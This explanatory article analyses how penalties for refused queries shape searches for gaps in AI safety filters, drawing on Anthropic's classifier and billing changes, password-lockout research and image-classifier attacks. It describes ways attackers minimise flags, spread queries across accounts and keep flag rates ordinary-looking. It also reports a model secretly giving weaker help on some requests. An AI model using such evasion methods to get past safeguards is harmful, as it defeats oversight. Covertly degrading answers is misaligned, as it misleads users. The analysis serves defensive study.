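# How the cost of refused requests shapes searches for gaps in AI safety filters

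## What a filter, a refusal and a retry are

An AI safety filter checks what people send to an AI model, or what the model writes back, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Companies that run chatbots put filters on subjects where a single good answer could do serious damage, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. A person can look for these gaps by sending a request, seeing whether the filter blocks it, then changing the wording and trying again.

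How long such a search takes depends on the filter and on what happens to the sender when a request is blocked. There may be no consequence, or the sender may pay a fraction of a cent, have to wait, get a warning or lose their account. Honest people face these consequences too, because filters block some of their requests by mistake.

### The filter and the model

A chatbot can turn down a request in two ways that look much the same to the user. In one, the language model itself writes the refusal, because its developer trained it to. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the research organisation GovAI, Ben Clifford describes the usual method, fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, for instance on sample replies to irresponsible requests or on people's scores for its answers.

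Alternatively, a separate classifier may block the exchange. A classifier is a model that only sorts its input into categories, here harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a design with two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

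A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that checks each answer together with the request that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This classifier was more accurate but used about 50% more compute, so they added a first check that uses less. The first check screens all traffic and passes only the exchanges it flags to the second, which in one version was about a tenth of the traffic.

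According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check what the user types and also the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads. A web page can therefore set off the filter even when the user wrote nothing objectionable.

Developers who build on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, see both kinds of refusal under one label. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that an extra field identifies the classifier when one was responsible. The classifier matters more for the consequences of a retry, because its decisions are easy to count. Clifford describes how a company can treat a user as high-risk if the input filter repeatedly blocks their requests, and then warn them, reduce their access or ban them.

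### Flags, refusals and mistakes

A flag is the filter's internal judgment that a query, meaning one request to the system, is harmful. A refusal is a flag that the user can see, because the system blocks the request. Many flags never become refusals. In the two-step design of Cunningham and colleagues, a flag from the first check, which uses little compute, only sends the exchange to a second classifier. If that classifier finds nothing wrong, the user gets a normal answer. They also ran their final system in "shadow" on real traffic, flagging exchanges without blocking them. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, whereas the 2025 system had refused 0.38%, about one in 260.

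A company can also act on a flag without telling the user. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with some requests about building advanced language models and did not notify the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that this policy caused a "huge outcry", and Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make these flags visible. The visible version is a fallback, in which the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model to answer and tells the user that the request was flagged.

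The classifier alone determines whether a query is flagged. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a filter for indecent images that flags a photograph of a puppy. This is a false positive, because the photograph is harmless. An attacker is looking for the opposite mistake, a harmful query that the filter allows.

Anthropic acknowledges the first kind of mistake. Its *Usage Policy* says that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and its technical documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that ordinary work in computer security, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger the classifiers. The 0.05% figure covers every flag, correct or mistaken, so false positives cannot exceed one exchange in 2,000 across all of that traffic. But most of the traffic has nothing to do with weapons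 or pathogens, so virologists could face a false positive rate many times higher with little effect on the overall average.

### What each retry reveals

The decision boundary is the line between what a filter allows and what it flags. Nobody outside the company can see it directly, but a sender learns from each visible response whether the filter allowed or flagged that query. These results accumulate as long as the filter stays the same.

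Suppose requests on some subject could be ranked on a scale of 1,000 steps, from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and the filter flags everything above a certain step. A searcher who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range after each response needs ten queries to find that step, because ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 positions. Without the responses, the searcher could not rule out any of the 1,000 steps. On average, about half of the ten queries will be refused.

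Real requests can vary in many ways at once, not just along a single scale, so ten responses locate the filter's boundary at only one spot. An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards across many harmful subjects, needs to locate far more of the boundary, so both the number of tries and the cost of each one matter.

A developer whose request to Claude is refused is usually told the policy area involved: cyber, bio, frontier_llm (help with building competing AI models), reasoning_extraction (attempts to copy out the model's internal reasoning) or general_harms. If the filter cuts an answer off midway, the developer can also see roughly where. Honest developers need this information to repair their software or send the request to another model, but attackers receive it too.

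Ordinary users also retry. Anthropic tells users whose conversation has dropped to a weaker model that editing the message before trying again often helps. A nurse rewording a question about an overdose and an attacker probing the filter may each send a second query that looks like an innocent correction, so telling them apart takes a longer record of their queries.

### The sender's bill

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote the cost of a search as a sum of two terms:

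cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Every query incurs a base cost, which covers fees, bandwidth, processing, and any slowdown from sending many queries. A flagged query also incurs an extra cost, such as a suspended account or a blocked internet address. When the extra cost is well above zero, the sender faces an asymmetric query cost, and the search with the fewest queries may no longer have the lowest total cost. For this reason, the paper's experiments on image filters count total queries and flagged queries separately. The paper acknowledges that the true costs are hard to estimate and vary between applications, and it recommends publishing both counts so that readers can apply their own cost estimates.

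Most flags do not end in a ban, so the penalty for a flag has to be an average. Economists have a standard way to calculate it. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated an offender as someone who weighs an offence against other uses of the same time and money. On the enforcement side, that decision depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment, which Becker converted into money. Multiplying the two gives the expected penalty.

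In an invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 queries at one cent each, and the filter flags 500 of them. If flags have no consequences, the search costs $10. But suppose one flag in 200 leads to a ban, and each ban costs the attacker $100 for a replacement account and the time to set it up. The expected penalty is then 1/200 × $100, or 50 cents per flag. The 500 flags lead to an average of 2.5 bans and add $250, which raises the expected cost of the search to $260.

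An honest business that gets four false positives in a year under the same rule has roughly a 2% chance of being banned. If losing the account would cost it $20,000 in interrupted work, the expected penalty is $100 per flag, or $400 in total, which is more than the attacker paid for 500 flags. The comparison would come out differently with other numbers, but the result here depends on the attacker having less to lose, not on the filter being careless.

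A certain charge of 50 cents and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 have the same expected penalty, so an authority can choose between likely, small penalties and unlikely, large ones. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the authority saves money by catching few of them and punishing them heavily, because catching people is expensive. The argument fails if offenders like risk. Becker inferred that they do from the common observation that they respond more to the odds of conviction than to the sentence.

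A policy of rare, heavy penalties has a further problem when applied to filters. The probability in Becker's model is an offender's chance of conviction, but a filter also flags people who have done nothing wrong, so the policy will eventually punish one of them severely. The form of the penalty also matters. A fine moves money from one party to another, so society as a whole loses almost nothing, while imprisonment harms the prisoner and takes money from everyone who pays for the prison. A mistaken ban is more like imprisonment, because the user loses the account, the company loses a customer, and nobody gains what they lost.

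### What a penalty can do

Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation by warning users or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating their access. Measures like these can hinder a search for filter gaps in four ways.

- Deterrence: people decide that trying is not worth it. They have to know about the penalty and believe in it, and whether they respond as Becker's model predicts is something that research on social media strikes can help to settle.
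- Removal: the person who tried can no longer try, deterred or not. Becker noted that prisoners cannot commit offences outside while they are inside. A ban is a leakier prison, because it removes an account and the person can open or buy another, which Anthropic's policy forbids but cannot by itself prevent.
- Delay: a rate limit, or cap on queries per account in a given time, stretches the search out. At 50 queries a day, 1,000 queries take 20 days, and the company may change the filter in the meantime.
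- Evidence: flags leave a record for investigators, even if the sender never notices them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026; it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities.

One ban can do all of this at once, which makes results hard to interpret. If attacks fall after a wave of bans, the attackers may have given up, or they may only be locked out until they find new accounts. Removal also has to reach the right person. Many businesses pass their customers' requests on to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), since October 20, 2026 a business has been able to identify the customer behind each request, so that enforcement can target that customer instead of the whole organisation.

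Withholding the answer is separate from these measures. A filter that doesn't penalize refused requests still keeps the answer from everyone who gives up after the first attempt, and adding a penalty affects the people who keep trying.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed how it bills refused requests. In 2025 it charged for the text the model produced before refusing. When Claude Fable 5 launched, a refusal that came before any output was free and did not count against rate limits, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, so an attempt refused at that stage cost less than a successful one. On September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed billing for these early refusals in three categories, bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It chose categories in which it measures few false positives. Early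 refusals in the cyber and general_harms categories are still free, but all refused requests now count against rate limits.

The sample refusal in the documentation has 412 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At Claude Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, it would cost about 0.4 cents, and a thousand of them would cost about $4. Anthropic charges these refusals at the same rate as any other request, so the change restores the base cost without adding a surcharge for the flag. Any real asymmetry has to come from account penalties: how many flags trigger one, how heavy it is, and how easily a banned person can return. This leaves open whether retries are free in practice, and what happens to attackers and honest users when they are not.

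## Password logins: limits on failed guesses

Login pages had to deal with retries without penalty long before AI filters did. Someone trying to break into an account can keep guessing passwords, and a program can make thousands of guesses an hour. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a paper on password security, cites an older survey by Joseph Bonneau and Sören Preibusch in which 126 of 150 sites still accepted a login after 100 failed attempts. Limits now seem more common. According to *Pass2Edit*, a 2023 paper on password guessing, 65% of top sites use lockouts, rate limits or similar measures, although the two figures may not cover comparable sites.

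### How sites limit guesses

The simplest limit is a lockout. The site counts wrong passwords on an account, returns the count to zero after a correct one, and stops accepting logins when the count reaches a fixed number, often three or ten. As Blocki and Zhang explain in *DALock* (2020), the owner may then have to reset the password by email, wait for a set time or solve a puzzle.

A site can instead make the user wait longer after each failure. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour. If the wait doubled after every failure until it reached an hour, an account owner who mistyped twice would wait a total of 90 seconds, while an attacker would need almost four days to make 100 guesses.

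CAPTCHAs are puzzles that people can solve more easily than programs can. They are meant to stop automated guessing altogether while taking an honest user only a few seconds. In practice they make each guess cost money, because attackers can pay people to solve the puzzles, and Blocki and Zhang note that neural networks have become better at solving them too. They also mention a proposal by Golla and colleagues in which everyone pays a small deposit to log in and gets it back on success. This is a simple example of an asymmetric query cost, since only people who never find the right password lose money.

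Risk-based checks use other information about the attempt, such as its internet address, location, browser and timing. A site may allow several tries from a familiar laptop but require further proof from an unknown device in another country. These checks sometimes challenge honest people who are travelling or have bought a new phone, and they can miss an attacker who uses a network of hijacked computers to send guesses from many ordinary-looking addresses.

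### The US federal rule

NIST sets the rules that US federal agencies follow for online logins. Its 2025 guidelines allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method, such as a password, on one account, though agencies may choose a lower limit. After the last allowed failure, the site must disable that method until the owner links it to the account again.

According to the guidelines, the number balances the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery when someone reaches the limit. In their example, a six-digit one-time code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of success.

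The limit applies only to consecutive failures, and NIST advises sites to disregard earlier ones once the owner logs in. A patient attacker can therefore keep guessing between the owner's logins. If the owner logs in every day without mistakes, even a limit of ten allows nine guesses a day, or more than 3,000 a year. The rule slows a search but doesn't limit the total number of guesses over the life of the account.

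### Why passwords that people choose fall faster

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If a machine picks one at random, ten different guesses succeed 0.1% of the time, and the order of the guesses makes no difference.

When people choose their own PINs, an attacker can try the popular ones first. Zou, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, report a success rate of 14% within ten guesses, 140 times the rate for a random PIN. Bank customers may choose somewhat better. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, used a survey of over 1,100 customers and two large sets of four-digit codes chosen for other purposes to estimate how people choose banking PINs. In slides on this research, *Guessing human-chosen secrets* (2012), Bonneau put the chance of guessing a PIN in six tries at 2%, or 8% for a thief who knows the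 owner's birthday, compared with 0.06% for a random PIN.

Longer passwords have the same weakness. Blocki and Zhang used real passwords from RockYou, Yahoo and LinkedIn, with between 33 and 69 million accounts in each dataset. The most common password was used by 0.89% of accounts at RockYou, 1.1% at Yahoo and 1.53% at LinkedIn. Trying Yahoo's most common password once on a random account was therefore slightly more likely to succeed than making 100 guesses at a random four-digit PIN.

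An attacker who knows something about the victim does much better still. Researchers often test such attacks with 100 guesses, which is also NIST's upper limit:

- With personal details about the victim, the system built by Zou, An and Wang, in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, guessed the passwords of between 12.54% and 31.63% of common users, depending on the dataset.
- With a password leaked from another site, the method of Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, succeeded against 25.40% of common users and 10.26% of security-savvy ones. This test covered only people whose two passwords differed.
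- With both kinds of information, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted online password guessing*, had already reached more than 73% of normal users and 32% of security-savvy ones.

Li and Wang also cite estimates that between 20% and 59% of users reuse a password exactly. If one of their passwords leaks, the attacker's first guess on another site may be right, in which case a limit on failed guesses won't help.

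A limit of 100 failed guesses therefore gives an attacker a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a random code, and perhaps a one in four chance of guessing the password of someone whose habits the attacker knows. To narrow this gap, NIST requires sites to reject common and compromised passwords. In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, NIST says that the list of banned passwords should cover those an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit. A much longer list adds little benefit, it says, because the limit would already stop the attacker before they tried the extra passwords.

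### Three strikes or ten

For a long time, login systems usually allowed three attempts. To find out how this limit affected honest users, Brostoff and Sasse, in *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (2003), analysed ten weeks of login records from 386 people on a system without the usual limit. Such records can show whether people who fail three times get in on a later try, which researchers could not observe under a three-attempt limit.

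About 10% of the login attempts failed. Brostoff and Sasse predicted that raising the limit from three to ten would cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites the same study as finding that a three-strike limit would unfairly lock out 31% of users. Both figures are estimates of how a different rule would have affected one group of users, since Brostoff and Sasse did not change the limit and measure the result. The login records also came from honest users, so they cannot show how many more accounts attackers would have broken into with a higher limit.

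The study nevertheless changed official advice. In 2015 CESG, the information security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Password Guidance*, which recommended allowing around ten attempts and cited Brostoff and Sasse as its source. University College London, where Sasse worked, later described this influence in *Human-centred security policy*, a submission to a national assessment of research. The submission quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the study had encouraged efforts to move away from a "three-attempts 'anchor'".

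Blocki and Zhang tested security in a simulation. They modelled a million honest users over 180 days, who made mistakes in 7.5% of login attempts, and an attacker who knew which passwords were popular and when each user would log in. They also proposed a third policy, DALock, which keeps the ten-strike limit but adds a second count that rises faster when the wrong guess is a popular password. If 3% of users have a password, guessing it adds three percentage points to the count. A rare password adds almost nothing, so owners who half-remember an unusual password can try several versions of it.

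The results below come from simulations in which the site had banned the 10,000 most common passwords.

| Policy | Accounts the attacker opened | Honest accounts locked when nobody was attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Three strikes | about 0.09% | 4% |
| Ten strikes | 1% | close to zero |
| DALock | about 0.05% | 0.08% |

Raising the limit from three failed guesses to ten almost eliminated mistaken lockouts but let the attacker into roughly ten times as many accounts. The ban on common passwords mattered even more. Without it, the attacker got into roughly 4% of accounts with the limit set at three.

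The 4% lockout rate is far below the 31% attributed to Brostoff and Sasse, perhaps partly because the simulation left out people who completely forget their passwords. The simulated attacker also had no information about individual victims, so DALock's advantage may be smaller against someone who starts with a victim's leaked password, which may not be a common one.

A site can set its own limit instead of copying either number. *Passlab* (2020), a paper on tools for system administrators, proposes choosing the largest limit that keeps an attacker's chance of getting in below a set level, given the passwords people actually use. In its example, an attacker who tries the eight most common passwords on a random account gets in less than 2% of the time.

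### Locking out the owner on purpose

A lockout blocks the account no matter who made the guesses, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner by typing wrong passwords. CESG warned about this in the same guidance that recommended ten attempts. Alec Muffett, commenting on CESG's *Making security better passwords* (2015), pointed out that someone who learned every system administrator's username could lock them all out.

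Unlocking accounts automatically after a while is only a limited help, because an attacker can lock them again. If ten wrong guesses lock an account for half an hour, 480 a day will keep the owner out permanently, and a program can easily send that many. Having staff unlock accounts by hand costs money. *CompChall* (2011), a paper on guessing attacks, cites a news report that eBay had avoided account locking because of the cost of customer support.

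NIST suggests puzzles, growing waits and risk-based checks to make it less likely that someone deliberately locks an owner out of their account. A puzzle slows the guesser but leaves the account open to its owner. A risk-based check can refuse an unknown device while still accepting the owner's usual laptop. Both are meant to penalize the guesser instead of the account, which is difficult because the site doesn't know who the guesser is.

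### One guess on each of many accounts

An attacker who doesn't care which account they open can avoid the limit by password spraying, which means trying one common password on many accounts before moving on to the next password. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020), a study of how password lengths leak, credits the observation to Pinkas and Sander, who also proposed using puzzles to slow guessing.

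At the rate Blocki and Zhang give for Yahoo, one password guess at each of a million accounts would open about 11,000 of them. The other 989,000 would each show one failed login, which looks like a typing mistake.

To notice the attack, the site has to count something other than failures per account. Blocki and Zhang describe a system called StopGuessing, which adds up the popularity of the wrong passwords coming from each internet address. When the total gets too high, the system rejects all logins from that address, even those with the correct password, without any sign that it is blocking them, so the attacker can no longer tell whether a guess was right. But an honest user at the same address would also see a correct password fail, which is why Blocki and Zhang avoided silent blocking in DALock. Attackers who can send guesses from thousands of addresses may also stay below this threshold.

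### What carries over to AI filters

Password spraying has a close counterpart in searches for filter gaps. A searcher who spreads queries over many accounts leaves only a few flags on each, so a company that counts flags per account may miss the search.

A password login counts failed guesses against the account under attack, whereas an AI company counts flags against the sender's account. If a login allows 100 failed guesses, ten attackers targeting the same account share those 100, and opening accounts of their own gives them no more. A sender flagged by an AI company may be able to open another account. Suppose one in every 1,000 wordings gets past a filter. An attacker limited to 100 random tries has about a 10% chance of finding one, but with ten accounts and 1,000 tries the chance rises to 63%.

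An attacker also gains more by getting past a filter than by guessing a password. The one correct password for a login opens a single account, but many different wordings may get past a filter, and one that works may keep working from any account until the company fixes the gap. An attacker can also learn more from a refusal than from a failed password, because similar requests tend to get similar results, while a login rejects a near miss and a wild guess in the same way.

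DALock's weighting of mistakes may work less well for filters than for passwords. It works there because an attacker without information about the victim has to guess popular passwords to have much chance of success. A company could count a flag for an apparent weapons request more heavily than a flag for a borderline request, but someone probing a filter tries to make harmful requests look harmless, so their flagged queries may come to resemble those of an honest researcher.

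It is harder to deliberately lock out an AI user, because flags normally come from requests sent through the user's own account. However, a web page that the model reads or a business's customers can also set off flags.

Mistaken penalties are harder to correct for AI services than for password logins. A locked-out account owner can usually regain access by proving who they are. A banned AI user who proves their identity still has to convince the company that the flagged requests were harmless.

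## Image filters: experiments that count refused queries separately

Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN almost always fail, because each wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 values. Suppose instead that a filter covers 10,000 positions along a line, allowing everything up to some position and flagging everything beyond it. A searcher could find the boundary in at most 14 queries by halving the remaining range with each query.

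Attacks on image classifiers rely on searches of this kind. Experiments with these attacks show how many queries the classifier flags and how the search changes when flagged queries carry a larger penalty than allowed ones.

### Where halving works

In these attacks, the searcher has a picture that the classifier flags and looks for an almost identical one that it allows. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so a program can blend the flagged picture with an unrelated, allowed picture in any proportion. These blends form a line between the two pictures, and the classifier's output changes somewhere along it. If the output changes only once, each query rules out everything on one side of the tested blend. If it changes several times, repeatedly halving the line still finds one of the changes, though perhaps not the one closest to the flagged picture.

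Unlike two images, two pieces of text have no continuous line between them. No sentence lies 37% of the way between a cake recipe and a request for help with a weapon, and changing one word can change the filter's decision or lose the meaning the searcher wanted to keep. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) suggest that their search method for images might also help attacks on language models, but they expect difficulties because text is discrete.

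The layout of the allowed and flagged regions also matters. In *Auditing*, Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2013) studied a learner for which only one of the two answers counts against it. Their example was a fraud investigator, who wastes effort only when a checked transaction turns out to be honest. If the answers change once along a line of *m* points, repeatedly halving the line can produce about log₂ *m* answers that count. Checking the points in order from the end where answers don't count, until the answer changes, produces just one.

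The next case replaces the line with a rectangle. If the penalized points lie inside the rectangle and the unpenalized ones outside, the learner can work inwards from each side and incur at most four penalties. If the unpenalized points are inside and the penalized ones outside, some arrangements of *m* points force the learner to incur a penalty for all *m*. A gap in a text filter may be more like this second layout, with a small allowed area surrounded by flagged requests. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a searcher can reduce the number of flags only by approaching the boundary from the allowed side.

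### Cutting the total number of queries

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It was the first effective attack on large image classifiers to use only the classifier's final answer. The attack starts with a heavily altered picture that fools the classifier and moves back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that still fool it. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the attack needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that fool the classifier.

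Later attacks needed fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a method that estimates which way the boundary slopes before choosing the next step. On small images, it succeeded about 70% of the time with 1,000 queries, a rate that the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000. By 2025, Xu, Cheng and colleagues could compare their attack with 13 earlier ones in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

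The number of queries an attack needs has kept falling. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 39 queries against a standard image classifier, compared with 263 for RayS, an attack from 2020. Against commercial image-labelling services, the new attack typically needed 10 to 20.

These papers all measure efficiency by total queries. So does *GuidedRay* (September 2026), which gives the attacker a fixed budget of queries and counts flagged and allowed queries equally against it. This makes sense for a labelling service that charges the same fee for every picture, but it leaves out most of what an attacker loses on a social network that bans users for flagged posts.

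### How many queries the classifier flags

Debenedetti and colleagues reran several attacks and counted the flagged queries. One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary classifier has no forbidden category, so they treated each picture's correct label as forbidden. For a picture of a tabby cat, every query the classifier still labelled "tabby cat" counted as flagged.

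The filter flagged at least half of the queries in every attack. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged, to get the total change across the picture below a set size. RayS, which limits the largest change to any single pixel, needed a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged. The Boundary Attack had the highest share of flagged queries, at 84%.

Such high shares naturally result from trying to save queries. A query is most informative when the searcher can't predict the answer, and if both answers are equally likely, the filter flags it half the time. As Salmani and colleagues point out, if a social network suspended users after ten violations, an attacker using one of these methods would lose an account after about 20 posts.

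### The egg-dropping puzzle

To reduce the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues borrowed from a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. An egg that survives a fall from one floor would also survive a fall from any lower floor. The supply of eggs is limited, but an egg that survives can be used again, so only broken eggs count against the supply.

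Searching for a filter's boundary is like the puzzle of finding the lowest floor from which a dropped egg breaks. Each floor is a position on the line from the allowed picture to the flagged one, and each broken egg is a flag. With one egg, the only sure way to find that floor is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs, a person can drop the first from every tenth floor, for example, until it breaks, and then use the second to check the floors skipped since the last safe drop, one by one from the lowest.

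For a line with 1,000 positions, the numbers are as follows.

| Search | Total queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | about 10 | about 5 |
| Two stages: jumps of about 32 positions, then single steps | up to about 63 | 2 |
| Single steps from the allowed end | up to 1,000 | 1 |

The search with the lowest total cost depends on how much a flag adds to the cost of a query. If an ordinary query costs 1 and a flag adds *f*, halving costs 10 + 5*f*, the two-stage search costs 63 + 2*f*, and the step-by-step search costs 1,000 + *f*. Halving and the two-stage search cost the same when 3*f* = 53, so the two-stage search costs less than halving once *f* exceeds about 18. The step-by-step search costs the least only when *f* exceeds about 940.

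These break-even points assume the worst case for the two slower searches. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, those searches need about half as many queries on average, and the break-even points fall to about 7 and 470. Under either assumption, a searcher has no reason to stop halving if a flagged query counts only slightly more than an unflagged one, but if it counts far more, sending hundreds of extra queries to avoid a single flag is worthwhile.

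### What happened on real classifiers

The trick works only for the part of an attack that measures the distance to the boundary along a line. Attacks also test small random changes at the boundary to find its slope. The searcher doesn't know in advance which of these changes the classifier will flag, so Debenedetti and colleagues saw no easy way to avoid flags in this step. RayS uses 64% of its queries to measure distances, but HopSkipJump uses only 7%. To reduce flags in HopSkipJump, the team had to replace its slope estimation with an older method that measures many distances.

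The redesigned attacks drew between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags than the originals. The 7.3-fold reduction was for OPT, an early and inefficient attack whose flags fell from 4,975 to 686. HopSkipJump, the best earlier attack of this type, drew only 953 flags without any redesign, so the improvement over it was much smaller.

The number of extra queries varied far more than the number of flags avoided. The table below compares two of the attacks on ImageNet. The counts for the redesigned versions are calculated from the reported ratios, and the last column uses the same cost formula as before.

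| Attack | Flags | Unflagged queries | Redesign pays off when a flag costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 244 | 84 | |
| RayS, redesigned | about 103 | about 290 | about 0.4 ordinary queries |
| HopSkipJump, original | 953 | 799 | |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 610 | about 1.1 million | about 3,300 ordinary queries |

Redesigning RayS is worthwhile almost regardless of how much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one. A two-stage version drew about 138 flags, fewer than the original, and also made 8% fewer unflagged queries. It reduced both because it stopped measuring as soon as it found a good enough improvement, which suggests that part of the saving came from a better search rather than from replacing flagged queries with unflagged ones.

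The redesigned HopSkipJump avoided about 340 flags but needed more than a million extra queries. Its unflagged queries increased by a factor of about 1,400, and those of the redesigned OPT by a factor of about 350. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. The HopSkipJump redesign saves money only if that ratio is above 3,300, so it may or may not do so on a real platform. Debenedetti and colleagues considered attacks of this type likely to be impractical.

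The redesigned HopSkipJump also shows why a company shouldn't judge accounts by the share of their queries that it flags. The filter flagged only about 0.05% of the attack's queries, which happens to match the share that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's newer classifier across all real traffic. The systems are very different, but with any filter, a searcher who sends enough allowed queries can have an ordinary-looking flag rate, even though the total number of flags would still stand out.

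### A commercial detector

The most realistic test used a commercial service that detects sexual content. The service scores each picture from 1 to 5, and Debenedetti and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as a flag. They ran both versions of RayS on 200 pictures. The original needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a change of a set size. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The changes were large enough to notice, although the pictures still showed the same content.

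On those numbers, the redesigned attack costs less than the original once a flag costs about as much as one ordinary query. If a flag costs as much as 1,000 ordinary queries, the original attack costs the equivalent of about 172,000 ordinary queries and the redesigned one about 79,000, less than half as much. But the redesigned attack still costs about 350 times as much as the original did when flags added no cost, which was 225.

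The difference looks smaller when counted in accounts. Facebook's rules at the time blocked a user from posting for one day after seven violations. If the attacker switched to a new account after every seven flags, the original attack would use about 25 accounts per picture and the redesigned one about 12. An attacker willing to wait out the one-day block would need fewer accounts but more time. Whether 12 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on how much it costs to replace one.

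An honest user benefits much less from this kind of planning. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph doesn't know that it is close to the filter's boundary and has no reason to approach that boundary in small steps. If the filter flags the photograph by mistake, the user faces the full penalty, while an attacker who has studied the system can avoid more than half of their flags.

### Charging for both kinds of query

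The redesigned attacks treat unflagged queries as if they used no resources. Salmani and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an example based on X (formerly Twitter), which allows 2,400 posts a day. They assume an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones, and a ban after ten violations. The attacker would lose 10 accounts to bans, but would need about 400 to send the unflagged queries if they opened a new account whenever they reached the daily limit.

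For the redesigned HopSkipJump, the counts from Debenedetti and colleagues give about 60 accounts for the flagged queries and 470 for the other queries, a less extreme ratio but in the same direction. The attacker could wait instead of opening more accounts. In the example of Salmani and colleagues, ten accounts posting at the daily limit would need about six weeks to send a million queries.

A rate limit and a penalty for flags therefore reinforce each other. A searcher who faces only the penalty can avoid flags by making many more allowed queries, while one who faces only the rate limit can keep halving the search interval and ignore the flags. When both apply, avoiding flags uses up more of the query limit, and saving queries triggers more flags.

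Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that use the costs of flagged and allowed queries to choose where to test next. Suppose a flagged query costs 9 and an allowed one costs 1. Repeatedly halving a line of 1,000 positions then costs about 50 on average. Their method instead tests a point one-tenth of the way from the allowed end, so the chance of a flag is one in ten, and repeats this with whatever part of the line remains. It takes roughly twice as many queries as halving, but only about two of them are flagged, so the average cost falls to about 38.

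This method is identical to halving when the two kinds of query cost the same, and it turns into the step-by-step search as flagged queries cost more. In a test on 100 images where a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an allowed one, halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

They also found a way to trigger fewer flags when estimating the slope of the boundary, which Debenedetti and colleagues had considered difficult. Their method tests random changes slightly further into the allowed region, where flags are rarer, instead of right at the boundary, and gives each flag more weight in the estimate. This helped more than the new line search in attacks that use most of their queries to estimate the slope.

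The paper reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. That figure mainly describes smaller changes to the picture for the same total cost, and it doesn't mean that the attacker's bill fell by 40%. The gains were largest when flags were expensive. With one of the best existing attacks, called CGBA, the median change to the picture fell only from 1.6 to 1.5 when a flagged query cost twice as much as an allowed one. When it cost 1,000 times as much, the change fell from 9.67 to 5.61, with a larger budget. (On this scale, Debenedetti and colleagues had used 10 as their target.)

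The same experiments show how a searcher with a small query budget fares when a refused query uses up much more of that budget than an allowed one. The figures below are for four attacks that use the new methods, all against the same classifier. Each allowed query counts as one unit.

| Cost of a flagged query | Total budget | Median change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
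| 1,000 | 15,000 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 4.4 to 10.7 |

When each flag cost 1,000, a budget of 15,000 paid for fewer than 15 flags. With that budget, the attacks made no visible progress and did no better than with a budget of 1,000. A searcher with about 17 times as much money could still get close to the target or well below it. The price of a flag therefore determined who could afford the search, but no price tested in these experiments made searching impossible for everyone.

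### Systems that respond to the attacker

No one in these experiments lost an account. The commercial detector expected its customers to submit sexual images and charged the same for every query. The researchers counted the flags and worked out afterwards what penalties they might have led to elsewhere. The results show how an attacker could respond to a penalty, but not whether real attackers would bother or whether a platform would have stopped them sooner.

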